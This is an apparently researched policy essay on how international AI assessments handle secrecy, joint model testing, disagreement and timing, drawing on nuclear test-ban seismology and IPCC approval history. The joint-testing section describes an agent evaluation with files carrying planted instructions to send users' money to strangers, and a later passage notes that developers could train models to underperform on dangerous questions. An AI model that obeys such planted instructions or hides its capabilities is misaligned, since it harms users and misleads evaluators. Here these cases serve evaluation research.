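In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which may widen the gap between what the US government knows about frontier models and what anyone else can learn. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing a model. The Treasury and two security agencies lead this work, while the civilian standards agency, NIST, only advises. Outsiders may therefore never learn which models the government has designated, or why.

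In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Protect Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, sued for information about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If an American group cannot get these documents by suing, a UN body with Chinese and Russian members is unlikely to get them either.

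Some of this secrecy is sensible, since the full details of a hacking test could help attackers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a reasonable compromise proposed by Canada's AI safety institute, in which evaluators would state a test's purpose and method clearly but withhold dangerous material, such as data on chemical weapons or working techniques for bypassing safeguards. That would often be enough for an assessment, because its writers need to know how hard the tasks were and how the testers scored them, but not the exploit itself.

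Governments can also cut off access that outsiders already have. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. Any outside scientist studying those models would have had to stop.

China moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list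 takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

These rules would probably make it harder for a Chinese company to give foreign evaluators the kind of access to unpublished work that Anthropic gave METR. Some researchers may also say less than the rules allow because they cannot tell whether a conversation with a foreign colleague counts as an export. In both countries, then, outsiders can study released models much more easily than those in development.

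### What the non-military limit leaves out

The UN Panel's mandate covers only non-military matters, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons. The Panel interprets this limit as also excluding malicious use of chemical and biological technologies "to the extent that they concern military domain". It can still consider misuse by non-state groups, such as terrorist cells, but it lists this among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It says studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop an engineered pathogen, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

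The line between civilian and military uses is hard to apply to real tests. If a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, that advice would help a cult and a state weapons programme alike, and the model's test score is the same whoever the user is. The same is true of an agent that finds flaws in software. The Panel can report such a score without discussing military users. But a minister who treats the Panel's list of dangers as complete will underestimate the total danger, and nobody has worked out by how much.

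The AI Safety Report is not bound by such a resolution and discusses biological and chemical weapons as a single subject, so governments can use it to fill part of the gap. Removing the Panel's limit would be risky, because Russia has asked for a strictly non-military report and a similar rule probably helped the Arctic Council. It would be better for the Panel to mark each chapter where the limit has excluded material, instead of explaining the limit once near the end.

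### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The United States and the Soviet Union managed some shared measurement of nuclear weapons, where each had at least as much to hide as rival states now have with AI. Some shared measurement may therefore be possible even on AI subjects that touch security, where much of the evidence is hidden.

In the late 1950s the American and Soviet governments wanted to know whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. Other countries can collect the radioactive dust from an explosion in the air, but an explosion deep underground may be detectable only by its seismic waves, which can look like those of a small earthquake. From 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts to decide what a monitoring system could detect. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the American delegation,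 and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet one.

The experts compared calculations and records for each method of detection: sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves. They had very little to compare for underground tests. The Americans brought recordings of Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion under Nevada in September 1957 and the first fully contained underground nuclear test. Using these recordings and their knowledge of earthquakes, the experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, with inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They expected the network to distinguish most earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion from nuclear tests, leaving 20 to 100 unexplained events a year.

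The agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958, just before talks on a treaty began, the United States set off more underground explosions, and the recordings suggested that bombs were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American negotiators announced in January 1959 that the network would perform as the conference had promised only for explosions of at least about 20 kilotons, rather than five. The Soviet side suspected that Washington was using science to escape a ban, and at first refused to reopen the report. Then an American physicist, Albert Latter, calculated that a bomb in a large underground cavity would send out a far weaker signal. When scientists from both sides met again at the end of 1959, they could not agree and filed separate conclusions.

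The Americans were right that the evidence had changed, but Soviet suspicion was understandable, since many officials in Washington did oppose a ban. The 1958 report lacked an agreed procedure for revisions. It based a firm number on one small explosion, so the first correction looked like a broken promise. By 1963 the two powers had still not settled how many inspections each would allow on its territory, and the treaty they signed that year with Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

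### The seismic group that began in 1976

In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. The group had no mandate to decide whether the exchange would be good enough to verify a test ban. Soviet and American seismologists worked in it for two decades, through the invasion of Afghanistan and the tension of the early 1980s.

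The group divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely send a few basic readings, such as a wave's arrival time and size, and would send the full recording, which reveals much more, only on request. International data centres would combine the readings to work out where and when an event had happened. They would leave each government to judge whether it was an earthquake or a bomb, so none would have to accept a foreign scientist's verdict on a possible treaty violation.

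The group then tested the system. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries sent their basic readings over the weather services' network for two months in late 1984. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings from about 60 stations, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The third began in 1995 and grew into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The plan for that system includes 170 seismic stations, nearly the same number as the land posts of 1958.

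The Soviet Union resisted the routine exchange of full seismic recordings until the mid-1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government came to favour it. The Reagan administration also accused Moscow of likely violations of a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Many seismologists answered that the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same bomb would look bigger on a distant instrument if it exploded in Kazakhstan.

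In 1988 the two governments tried to settle the question by direct measurement. Soviet scientists took their own instruments to Nevada in August and measured an American explosion at close range. American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan in September. This Joint Verification Experiment let both sides check their distant readings against a known explosion, and in 1990 they ratified the 1974 treaty.

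Seismologists gave governments a common record of earthquakes and explosions, though better measurement did not remove the political disagreements. Experts still argue about what size of muffled explosion the network could miss, and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. An AI assessment needs a roughly similar record of what models can do.

### What AI institutes have tested together

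The closest equivalent to the seismic group in AI is a network of government institutes that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

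The network has published three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, in 2025, network members gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and found that safety behaviour varied between languages.

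The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. The Singapore-led part drew on 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and the participants translated material from English into eight other languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili. The tools were simulated, so nobody was harmed when a fraud succeeded.

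Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, an agent might open a file at the user's request and find a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. It passed if it ignored the instruction and failed if it obeyed it or refused the user's request altogether. Two other AI models graded every attempt, human annotators then gave their own verdicts, and the team counted how often the human and AI verdicts differed.

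The institutes said they cared more about method than about scores, and they identified the models only by letters. This probably made cooperation easier, since no company or country had a result to dispute. It also makes the exercise much less useful to an assessment, because ministers would not learn which model mishandles passwords.

The members had unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three exercises and found that those in charge also ran the models. Kenya helped to label results in earlier work and was writing new fraud tasks and tools by the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model. The study calls this a "control gap", meaning that a country can contribute to a test without any power over how others carry it out. Kenya may accept this for now, but China and the United States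 would not accept it from each other, so a test that included both would need each to run the models itself.

The United States took no part in the third exercise, but it remains a member of the network and hosted its meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to UK AISI, which coordinates the network in 2026, the members increasingly agreed there on basic principles of testing. Two months later, NIST (2026) said that its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for sound measurement. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first common guidance. In November, Adan and colleagues still counted three published joint tests, so the members have lately made more progress in agreeing on test methods than in running joint tests.

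No Chinese government institute took part in any of the three, although Mandarin was one of the languages in the last two. In July 2026, however, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organizations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models, as Tanner and colleagues report. This could lead to a testing system that competes with the existing network's, but it could also give that network a Chinese institution to talk to.

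### Two teams, 400 tasks and a gap of 12 points

Suppose an American team and a Chinese team download the same open model and test it on 400 tasks they agreed on. The American team reports that the model solved 248 tasks (62%), and the Chinese team reports 200 (50%). Newspapers in each country accuse the other side of cheating.

The teams should first ask whether the gap could be luck. If they treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

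√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The 12-point gap is about 3.4 times its standard error, so something other than chance almost certainly contributed to it. If both teams were measuring the same success rate, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 5 to 19 points.

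The calculation doesn't account for both teams using the same tasks. Suppose both runs solved 170 tasks, only the American run solved 78, only the Chinese run solved 30, and neither solved the other 122. The standard error then falls to about 2.5 points, which makes luck an even less likely explanation. More usefully, the teams can read what the model did on each of the 108 tasks where their results differed.

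Most of the possible causes are mundane. The table draws largely on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026.

| Possible cause | How it could produce the gap | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | One team adjusted its instructions to suit the model, and the other used a standard form | Run each team's prompts on both systems |
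| **Language** | A poor translation made some tasks harder or changed their meaning | Have bilingual experts compare the versions, and run both in the original language |
| **Tools** | One team's model could search the internet, and perhaps find the answers there | Match the tools and internet access, and search the records for cheating |
| **Settings** | One team let the model reason for longer, or counted the best of several attempts | Use the same reasoning effort and number of attempts |
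| **Computing service** | One team's provider ran a compressed or faulty copy of the model | Compare the model files, and check scores on a test with known results |
| **Refusals** | The model declined more tasks because of how one team worded them | Count refusals separately from failed attempts |
| **Grading** | The teams used different AI graders or marked partial answers differently | Have each team grade the other's answers |

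The two teams could quickly narrow down the cause of the 12-point gap by swapping tests. Each team would run the other's complete test, including the prompts and grader, on its own machines. If the Chinese test still gives about 50% on American machines, the test is causing the gap. If it gives 62% there, the cause is probably how the Chinese team was running the model. The result might well fall in between, because several small causes can add up to 12 points.

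Both teams could have been right to report their scores. The 62% might show how well the model performs for a skilled user, and the 50% how well it performs for an ordinary one. An assessment could report both scores and explain the difference, which would be more informative for governments than an average of 56%.

A team might still cheat to make a rival's model look dangerous or its own country's model look harmless. But this is a poor strategy with an open model, because a third team in Singapore could download the same file and expose the cheating. Suspicion becomes reasonable if one team refuses to share its records, or if, after the swap, the gap remains only on politically sensitive tasks.

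### How far the seismic example applies

Open models are the part of AI most like seismology, because anyone with enough hardware can examine a released model, much as any country can record a wave that reaches its territory. Rival teams could also copy seismology's two levels of data, first exchanging scores and settings, then handing over the full records of particular runs on request. Like the seismic data centres, a joint test could report what a model did and leave each government to decide how dangerous that was.

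However, the most capable models are mostly closed, and they produce no signal that can be detected from abroad. Instruments in Norway could record an underground explosion in Kazakhstan without Moscow's consent, but if a laboratory in California or Hangzhou trains a model that can design a virus and tells nobody, foreign scientists have nothing to record. For such models, the nearest equivalent to the 1988 experiment would be for American and Chinese testers to visit a data centre in each other's country. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that soon.

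Seismologists also had a stable unit of measurement, since a kiloton was the same in 1991 as in 1958, whereas a set of AI tasks can become too easy within a year or two. Publishing the tasks makes a test easier for others to repeat, but it also lets developers train on them, by accident or on purpose. A developer could also train a model to do badly when it detects a dangerous question, much as a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a cavity. Scientists could at least estimate how much a cavity would muffle the signal, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of a model's ability is hidden.

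Joint testing could therefore begin with an open model and harmless tasks, so that the two sides can learn each other's methods at little risk. The seismic group held its first full trial eight years after its first meeting. AI institutes would have to move much faster, and they should agree before the first run on how to correct a published result, so that new evidence does not wreck the work as it did in 1959.

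## How disagreement becomes agreed text

Assessments differ in who decides the wording when experts disagree about the evidence. The IPCC gives every government a veto over its summary, the AI Safety Report leaves the decision to its chair and writers, and the UN Panel's members decide among themselves.

### Three ways to settle a sentence

Governments agree on the outline of an IPCC report before anyone writes it, so they can try to keep a topic out from the start. Scientists then write the report by themselves, and governments comment on a later draft and on the draft summary for policymakers. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how delegates and authors then spend about a week approving the summary line by line:

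1. The chair opens a sentence for discussion, and delegates ask for changes.
2. The authors judge whether each change is consistent with the full report, and suggest wording.
3. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they talk to the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.
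4. Any agreed wording returns to the full meeting and passes when nobody asks to speak.
5. If no wording works, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or they can agree to delete the sentence.

IPCC authors have no formal veto, but governments that changed a sentence against the authors' will would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalls that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

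Under the UK government's rules for the first AI Safety Report, the chair and secretariat were to seek consensus among the advisory panel that governments had nominated. If they failed, the chair decided. Panel members who still disagreed with the near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules covered only the two versions of the first report and were due for review before any later one.

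The second report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a somewhat different process. The writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under Bengio's leadership, and the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only". The writers used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The report doesn't mention dissenting footnotes, so it is unclear whether a nominee from China or India could still ask for one. It should state whether they could, because the right to put a disagreement in print was the strongest protection the 2024 rules gave governments that lost an argument.

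The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published even less about its method. It says that its July 2026 report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. It adds that the agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". A reader cannot tell from these phrases whether a sentence needed the support of 39 members or 25.

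### The Berlin meeting of April 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on mitigation (limiting climate change by cutting emissions). Governments were also negotiating a climate agreement that they hoped to adopt in Paris the following year. Several draft figures sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had grown.

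Delegates argued about these groups for three days, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The assessment's authors said income determined emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed, and that four groups best showed the differences between countries. Several developing countries objected that income "does not capture history", since rich countries had been emitting for much longer. They also feared the figures would shift the burden of cutting emissions onto countries that had only recently become richer.

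The objectors had a reasonable scientific point too. The authors had grouped countries by income at a single date. A country that industrializes quickly can end up in a higher group, so emissions in that group may seem to grow fast partly because of how the authors chose its members. This would have justified a caveat or a second figure with different groups. But the objectors also rejected both a footnote saying the groups had no meaning outside the IPCC and a new version that kept nearly the same groups without calling them income groups.

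On the Friday evening the co-chairs gave up, and delegates deleted three figures and part of a fourth, along with the text on emissions by region and income. They then argued over whether the summary could still refer readers to the chapters containing the evidence, and deleted those references too.

The section on international cooperation also shrank, from 677 words to 233. Five days after the meeting, Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist mainly responsible for the section, wrote to the co-chairs in a letter published in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins 2014). In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he explained that governments had cut the text because it conflicted with their negotiating positions, not because they doubted its scientific validity. When *Science* asked whether the document had become a summary *by* policymakers, co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer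 answered "no", though he would have liked a more far-reaching consensus, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014).

Some of the deleted material would probably have helped the objectors. One deleted comparison counted emissions where people consume goods instead of where factories make them, which makes exporters such as China look better. Grouping countries by income would also have shown how little the poorest countries emit.

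#### What approval bought

The approved summary still contained unwelcome findings. It said emissions had grown faster between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the three previous decades, and that governments' existing pledges did not fit a cost-effective path to limiting warming to 2°C. Every government had approved these statements, so any of them would have found it awkward to dispute the science in the climate talks. De Pryck adds that campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits.

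A government can approve a summary without accepting it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report at the UN climate conference.

The income groups also stayed in the full mitigation report and its technical summary, which governments accept as a whole rather than line by line. The IPCC (2014) recorded reservations from thirteen named delegations, including Saudi Arabia, India and Venezuela, ten of which attached statements. According to Third World Network, Saudi Arabia declared that it would not consider itself bound by the groups. At the next session, according to the IPCC, it asked that anyone presenting the relevant parts of the technical summary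 mention the reservations.

The full report therefore worked much better than the summary. The scientists kept their analysis, and the governments that disliked it said so openly. But far fewer people read the full report. *The Politics of Approval* describes the summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated products, with sentences that end up in ministers' speeches and news coverage.

### Does approval weaken the science?

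*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from two rounds of assessment. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The 2014 mitigation summary grew by 27%, not counting the words in figures and tables. The text on cumulative carbon emissions, a sensitive subject for the negotiations, nearly doubled in the 2013 summary of climate science.

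They also traced all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The summary's authors made 598 before the approval meeting, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The 288 changes made at the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, additional examples and emphasis. On a standard measure of readability, four of the eight summaries improved and four got worse.

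This is good evidence that governments don't usually remove much of the substance from the text, but weaker evidence that they leave the science intact, because adding caveats also makes a sentence longer. Mach and colleagues also classified the purpose of each change themselves, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary. Field called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

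The comparison also cannot detect any self-censorship during drafting. De Pryck notes that authors look for governments' "red lines" as they write, which can lead them to censor themselves. If an author leaves out a finding because Saudi Arabia or the United States would fight it, the finding is missing from both versions. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on one author's experience of writing an IPCC chapter, suggests that repeated rounds of criticism may also lead scientists to avoid clear statements.

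Governments may also influence a report through authors who share their nationality. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that these ties can bias a report, using the latest IPCC mitigation summary as their case. If they are right, governments would still have influence even if they lost their veto.

Approval seems to do the most damage where a finding affects a government's bargaining position. Governments and authors deleted 33 words from the 2014 mitigation summary for every 100 they added. In six of the other seven summaries, they deleted between 7 and 17. Several countries tried to weaken or remove a 2023 summary's references to the environmental harm from fossil fuels and meat, according to Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*. A government-approved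 AI summary would face the same problem with export controls, military uses and comparisons between American and Chinese models.

### A model with three states

To compare the rules in a simple model, suppose three states are discussing what AI agents can do in cyberattacks, and a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strong the printed claim is. At 3, the report says that agents can help skilled attackers with some steps. At 6, it says that agents have exploited unknown flaws in tests, with some human help. At 7, it says that agents can exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help.

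State A accepts any claim up to 8, B up to 6 and C up to 3. The evidence supports 7. If all three must agree, the report can print no more than the lowest of these numbers:

min(7, 8, 6, 3) = 3

| Rule | Strength printed | Who objects | Shortfall from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three must agree** | 3 | Nobody | 4 |
| **Two of the three must agree** | 6 | C | 1 |
| **The chair decides** | 7 | B and C | 0 |
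| **All must agree, but C is no longer a member** | 6 | C, from outside | 1 |

Exclusion is tempting partly because removing C doubles the strength of the claim. But A and B could print the same sentence by outvoting C, and they would keep C's experts and data. If C leaves and stops sharing its test results, the evidence for 7 may be weaker.

Unanimity also gives negotiators a useful starting point, which the table doesn't show. Readers who know the rule can treat 3 as a minimum that even the most reluctant state accepts. But they can't tell whether the scientists would have written 3 or 7.

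Real disputes rarely fit on one scale. In Berlin, the two sides disagreed about how to sort countries, so nobody could find a weaker version of the income groups that both would accept. The result was a deletion, which is closer to 0 than to 3.

The limits that states accept can also change during the talks. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the references to cumulative emissions in the 2013 climate science summary, and these were reportedly the last part that governments approved, according to *Changing climate change*. The references survived partly because the summary's authors had expected the objections and prepared for them. But a state may also understate what it would accept, hoping to get something in return for a later concession.

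Finally, the model assumes that everyone knows what the evidence supports. Suppose C has run the same tests and found that the agents had seen some of the answers, so the evidence really supports only 4. The chair's 7 is then three points too high, while the unanimous 3 is only one point too low. So under any rule, objectors should have to give reasons, and the authors should have to answer them.

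### How the AI reports express doubt

The 2026 AI Safety Report says it is "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This is honest, but without knowing how likely each outcome is, a minister can prepare for whichever is most convenient. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific by using scenarios and forecasts from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

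Their wording on biological weapons is precise, but an official reading it in a hurry or in translation could easily misunderstand it. They write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests had failed to show that the models were safe, which is different from showing that they were dangerous.

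The UN Panel's report says that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. Forty people can agree to this sentence while holding very different views of the danger, so it is a poor guide to what they think.

The Panel handles jobs better at first, because it shows readers that the evidence conflicts. It reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. But the Panel then says this difference is evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the studies may also have looked at different workers or compared them in different ways. The Panel should have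 given the competing explanations and said which members favoured each, and why.

Part of the difficulty is that there is no standard way to calculate such risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best methods. Researchers studying catastrophic risks from AI mostly express uncertainty through discussion or alternative scenarios, and seldom through probabilities.

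### One voice or visible dissent

Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who criticized the UN Panel's independence, argue that the Panel smoothed over its disagreements even though its mandate is to document them. They consider disagreement among forty experts normal, "not a defect to be managed away", so they want the Panel to present it openly.

The case for a common voice is that governments already have plenty of conflicting advice. Ressa said the members had found a shared language in the science, and hoped the report would bring countries "together to the same reality", according to Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*. Officials in China and the United States have a reason to take a sentence seriously when experts from both countries sign it, whereas each government could quote its own experts if they split by nationality.

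A common voice is persuasive, however, only if readers believe that members were free to disagree. The Panel's current disclaimer weakens that belief because it lets any member disown any sentence. If officials in Beijing complained about the warning on "authoritarian capture", a Chinese member could reply that nobody had asked the members to endorse every point. The disclaimer therefore protects members, but it also makes their signatures weaker evidence that they agree with the text.

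The Umeå researchers are therefore mostly right, though they may underestimate the harm visible dissent could do to some members. The Panel can still report a shared view on most subjects. It should mark the few findings on which members remained divided after discussion, and say plainly that members accept the rest. Governments would then know which sentences the whole Panel supports.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes building agreement among researchers before anyone drafts a report. Bommasani calls the AI Safety Report the best available synthesis of the evidence, but says it is meant to report existing agreement and no established process creates that agreement. He suggests that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should run one. That could help with technical disputes, such as how far test scores predict real performance, but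 would be less useful for disputes between governments. The conference's ties to AI companies would also raise the same suspicions as the Panel's members do.

### Comparing the remedies

Signed dissents preserve the main text and show who disagrees. They suit government nominees, since a government that objects can be expected to defend its position in public. However, De Pryck finds that even governments dislike being named in the IPCC's summaries and prefer to have their reservations recorded in the minutes, where few people will see them. For individual experts, signing may be dangerous, because a Russian or Chinese member could come under pressure at home both for dissenting and for failing to dissent. The Panel could let members choose between signing a note and having it attributed to "some members". Both kinds of note should be short and cite evidence, or a hostile government could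 encourage its nationals to attach one to every page.

A confidence scale is more useful when experts agree on what a claim says but differ on how sure they are. The IPCC grades its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high". Where the evidence allows, it also gives a likelihood with a defined range, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. In the model, state C might accept a claim of strength 7 if it is marked "medium confidence". Authors can then keep the claim without pretending that everyone is certain. The labels can also become a subject of bargaining, so the scientists should assign them.

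AI assessments could adopt confidence levels now. Defined probabilities would suit some claims, such as whether a model will pass a particular test next year, but there is no sound basis yet for assigning a probability to a catastrophe. A precise figure for a catastrophe might start an argument about the number and distract from the evidence.

Separate scientific and political summaries would prevent a repeat of Berlin more directly. The experts would publish their own short summary first, and governments would then negotiate a statement about what they accept. De Pryck reports a similar proposal to give more prominence to the IPCC's technical summaries. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI is already meant to produce "common understandings" among governments, so it could provide the political text without changing the Panel's report. The 2004 Arctic dispute suggests that publishing the science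 first matters, because governments can't make scientists change findings they have already published. The Panel should also forbid later edits to match the political text. In 2014, the IPCC adjusted its full mitigation report after the Berlin meeting to match the approved summary.

Governments may feel no ownership of a scientific summary they didn't approve, and can ignore it more easily. For AI, this drawback seems acceptable. The UN Panel has no line-by-line approval, and introducing it would give the United States, China and Russia a veto over the sentences that other countries most need to read.

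The AI Safety Report's outside reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products it assesses. These companies can correct technical errors that nobody else would notice, but they also have an interest in the wording. Publishing the reviewers' comments with the writers' replies would let readers see whether a company had persuaded the writers to drop a finding.

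Reviewers can also examine the institution itself. After critics found errors in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, for an independent review. After the council reported in 2010, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors and a conflict-of-interest policy, and changed how it handles uncertainty. Such a review can show whether authors treat objections from different countries alike, though it can't settle a dispute over one sentence. The UN Panel should commission one before a mistake forces it to, and include both Chinese and American reviewers.

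## Whether reports arrive in time and get used

The AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's first report both describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems change faster than researchers can measure their effects, so a government that waits for firm evidence may act too late. The AI Safety Report also stresses that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work. The UN Panel's report puts more weight on the danger of acting too late.

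Suppose a safety rule would cost 10 units today and would completely prevent a harm of 100 units, if the danger is real. In a year everyone will know whether it is real, but by then the rule would prevent only half the harm. Acting now costs 10 either way. Waiting costs nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and 60 if it is real: 10 for the late rule and 50 for the harm it fails to prevent. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting now is cheaper on average when

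10 < 60p, or p > 1/6.

If a late rule worked as well as an early one, waiting would always be better. The dilemma therefore arises only where delay does irreversible damage. It is also milder for rules that impose little burden or are easy to repeal, such as a duty to report incidents. A minister facing this dilemma mainly needs to know whether the chance of harm is nearer one in twenty or one in three, and the UN Panel's warning of what "may" happen does not help them judge that.

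### How quickly a report goes out of date

Both AI assessments come out about once a year, far more often than those of the IPCC or its biodiversity counterpart. An interim version of the AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

Some of the evidence can change a lot even within a year. The table shows how much the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would grow between reports if it kept doubling at the rate the UN Panel cites.

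| Time between reports | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 times as long | 2.8 times |
| One year (UN Panel) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Three years (biodiversity) | 35 times | 512 times |
| Six and a half years (IPCC) | About 2,300 times | About 740,000 times |

The bottom row suggests that an IPCC-style cycle would be far too slow to track what AI agents can do. It is not a forecast, because trends of this kind are unlikely to last six years.

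Evidence on other subjects arrives more slowly. Bengio told journalists on 1 July 2026 that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing. Such studies therefore tend to describe the effects of models that companies have since replaced. More frequent reports would not fix this, because they would have no new studies to include. It would make more sense to report on capabilities several times a year, and on jobs or schooling less often but with more review. The AI Safety Report's team moved in this direction with two short "key updates" in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

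The UN Panel can do something similar with its thematic briefs. Its announced topics include the environment, child safety, how well governance measures work, and AI in space, courts and financial markets. Child safety is urgent, but most of the others could probably wait for the annual report. A brief on AI agents every few months would fill a bigger gap.

### What the UN Panel gave up for speed

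The UN Panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. Ressa said at the same briefing that the writing took about a month and a half. The Panel put off wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, whereas the AI Safety Report's drafts go through two rounds of outside review.

The executive summary of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains at least one mistake. It states that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", but the report's chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60%, the starting year as 1940 and the country as the United States. The missing country matters most, because a minister in Senegal could take an American finding for a global one. The Panel's website offers the summary in all six UN languages but the full report only in English and French, so an official who reads only Chinese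 or Russian cannot compare the two.

Delegates had five days to read the report before the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A later report would have been more accurate but would have missed the session. The haste was probably justified, since the Panel labelled the report preliminary and governments would otherwise have met without any shared evidence. The Panel has ten months to prepare for the second session, in May 2027, so it will have much less excuse for similar errors.

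### The reports' claims, checked in December 2026

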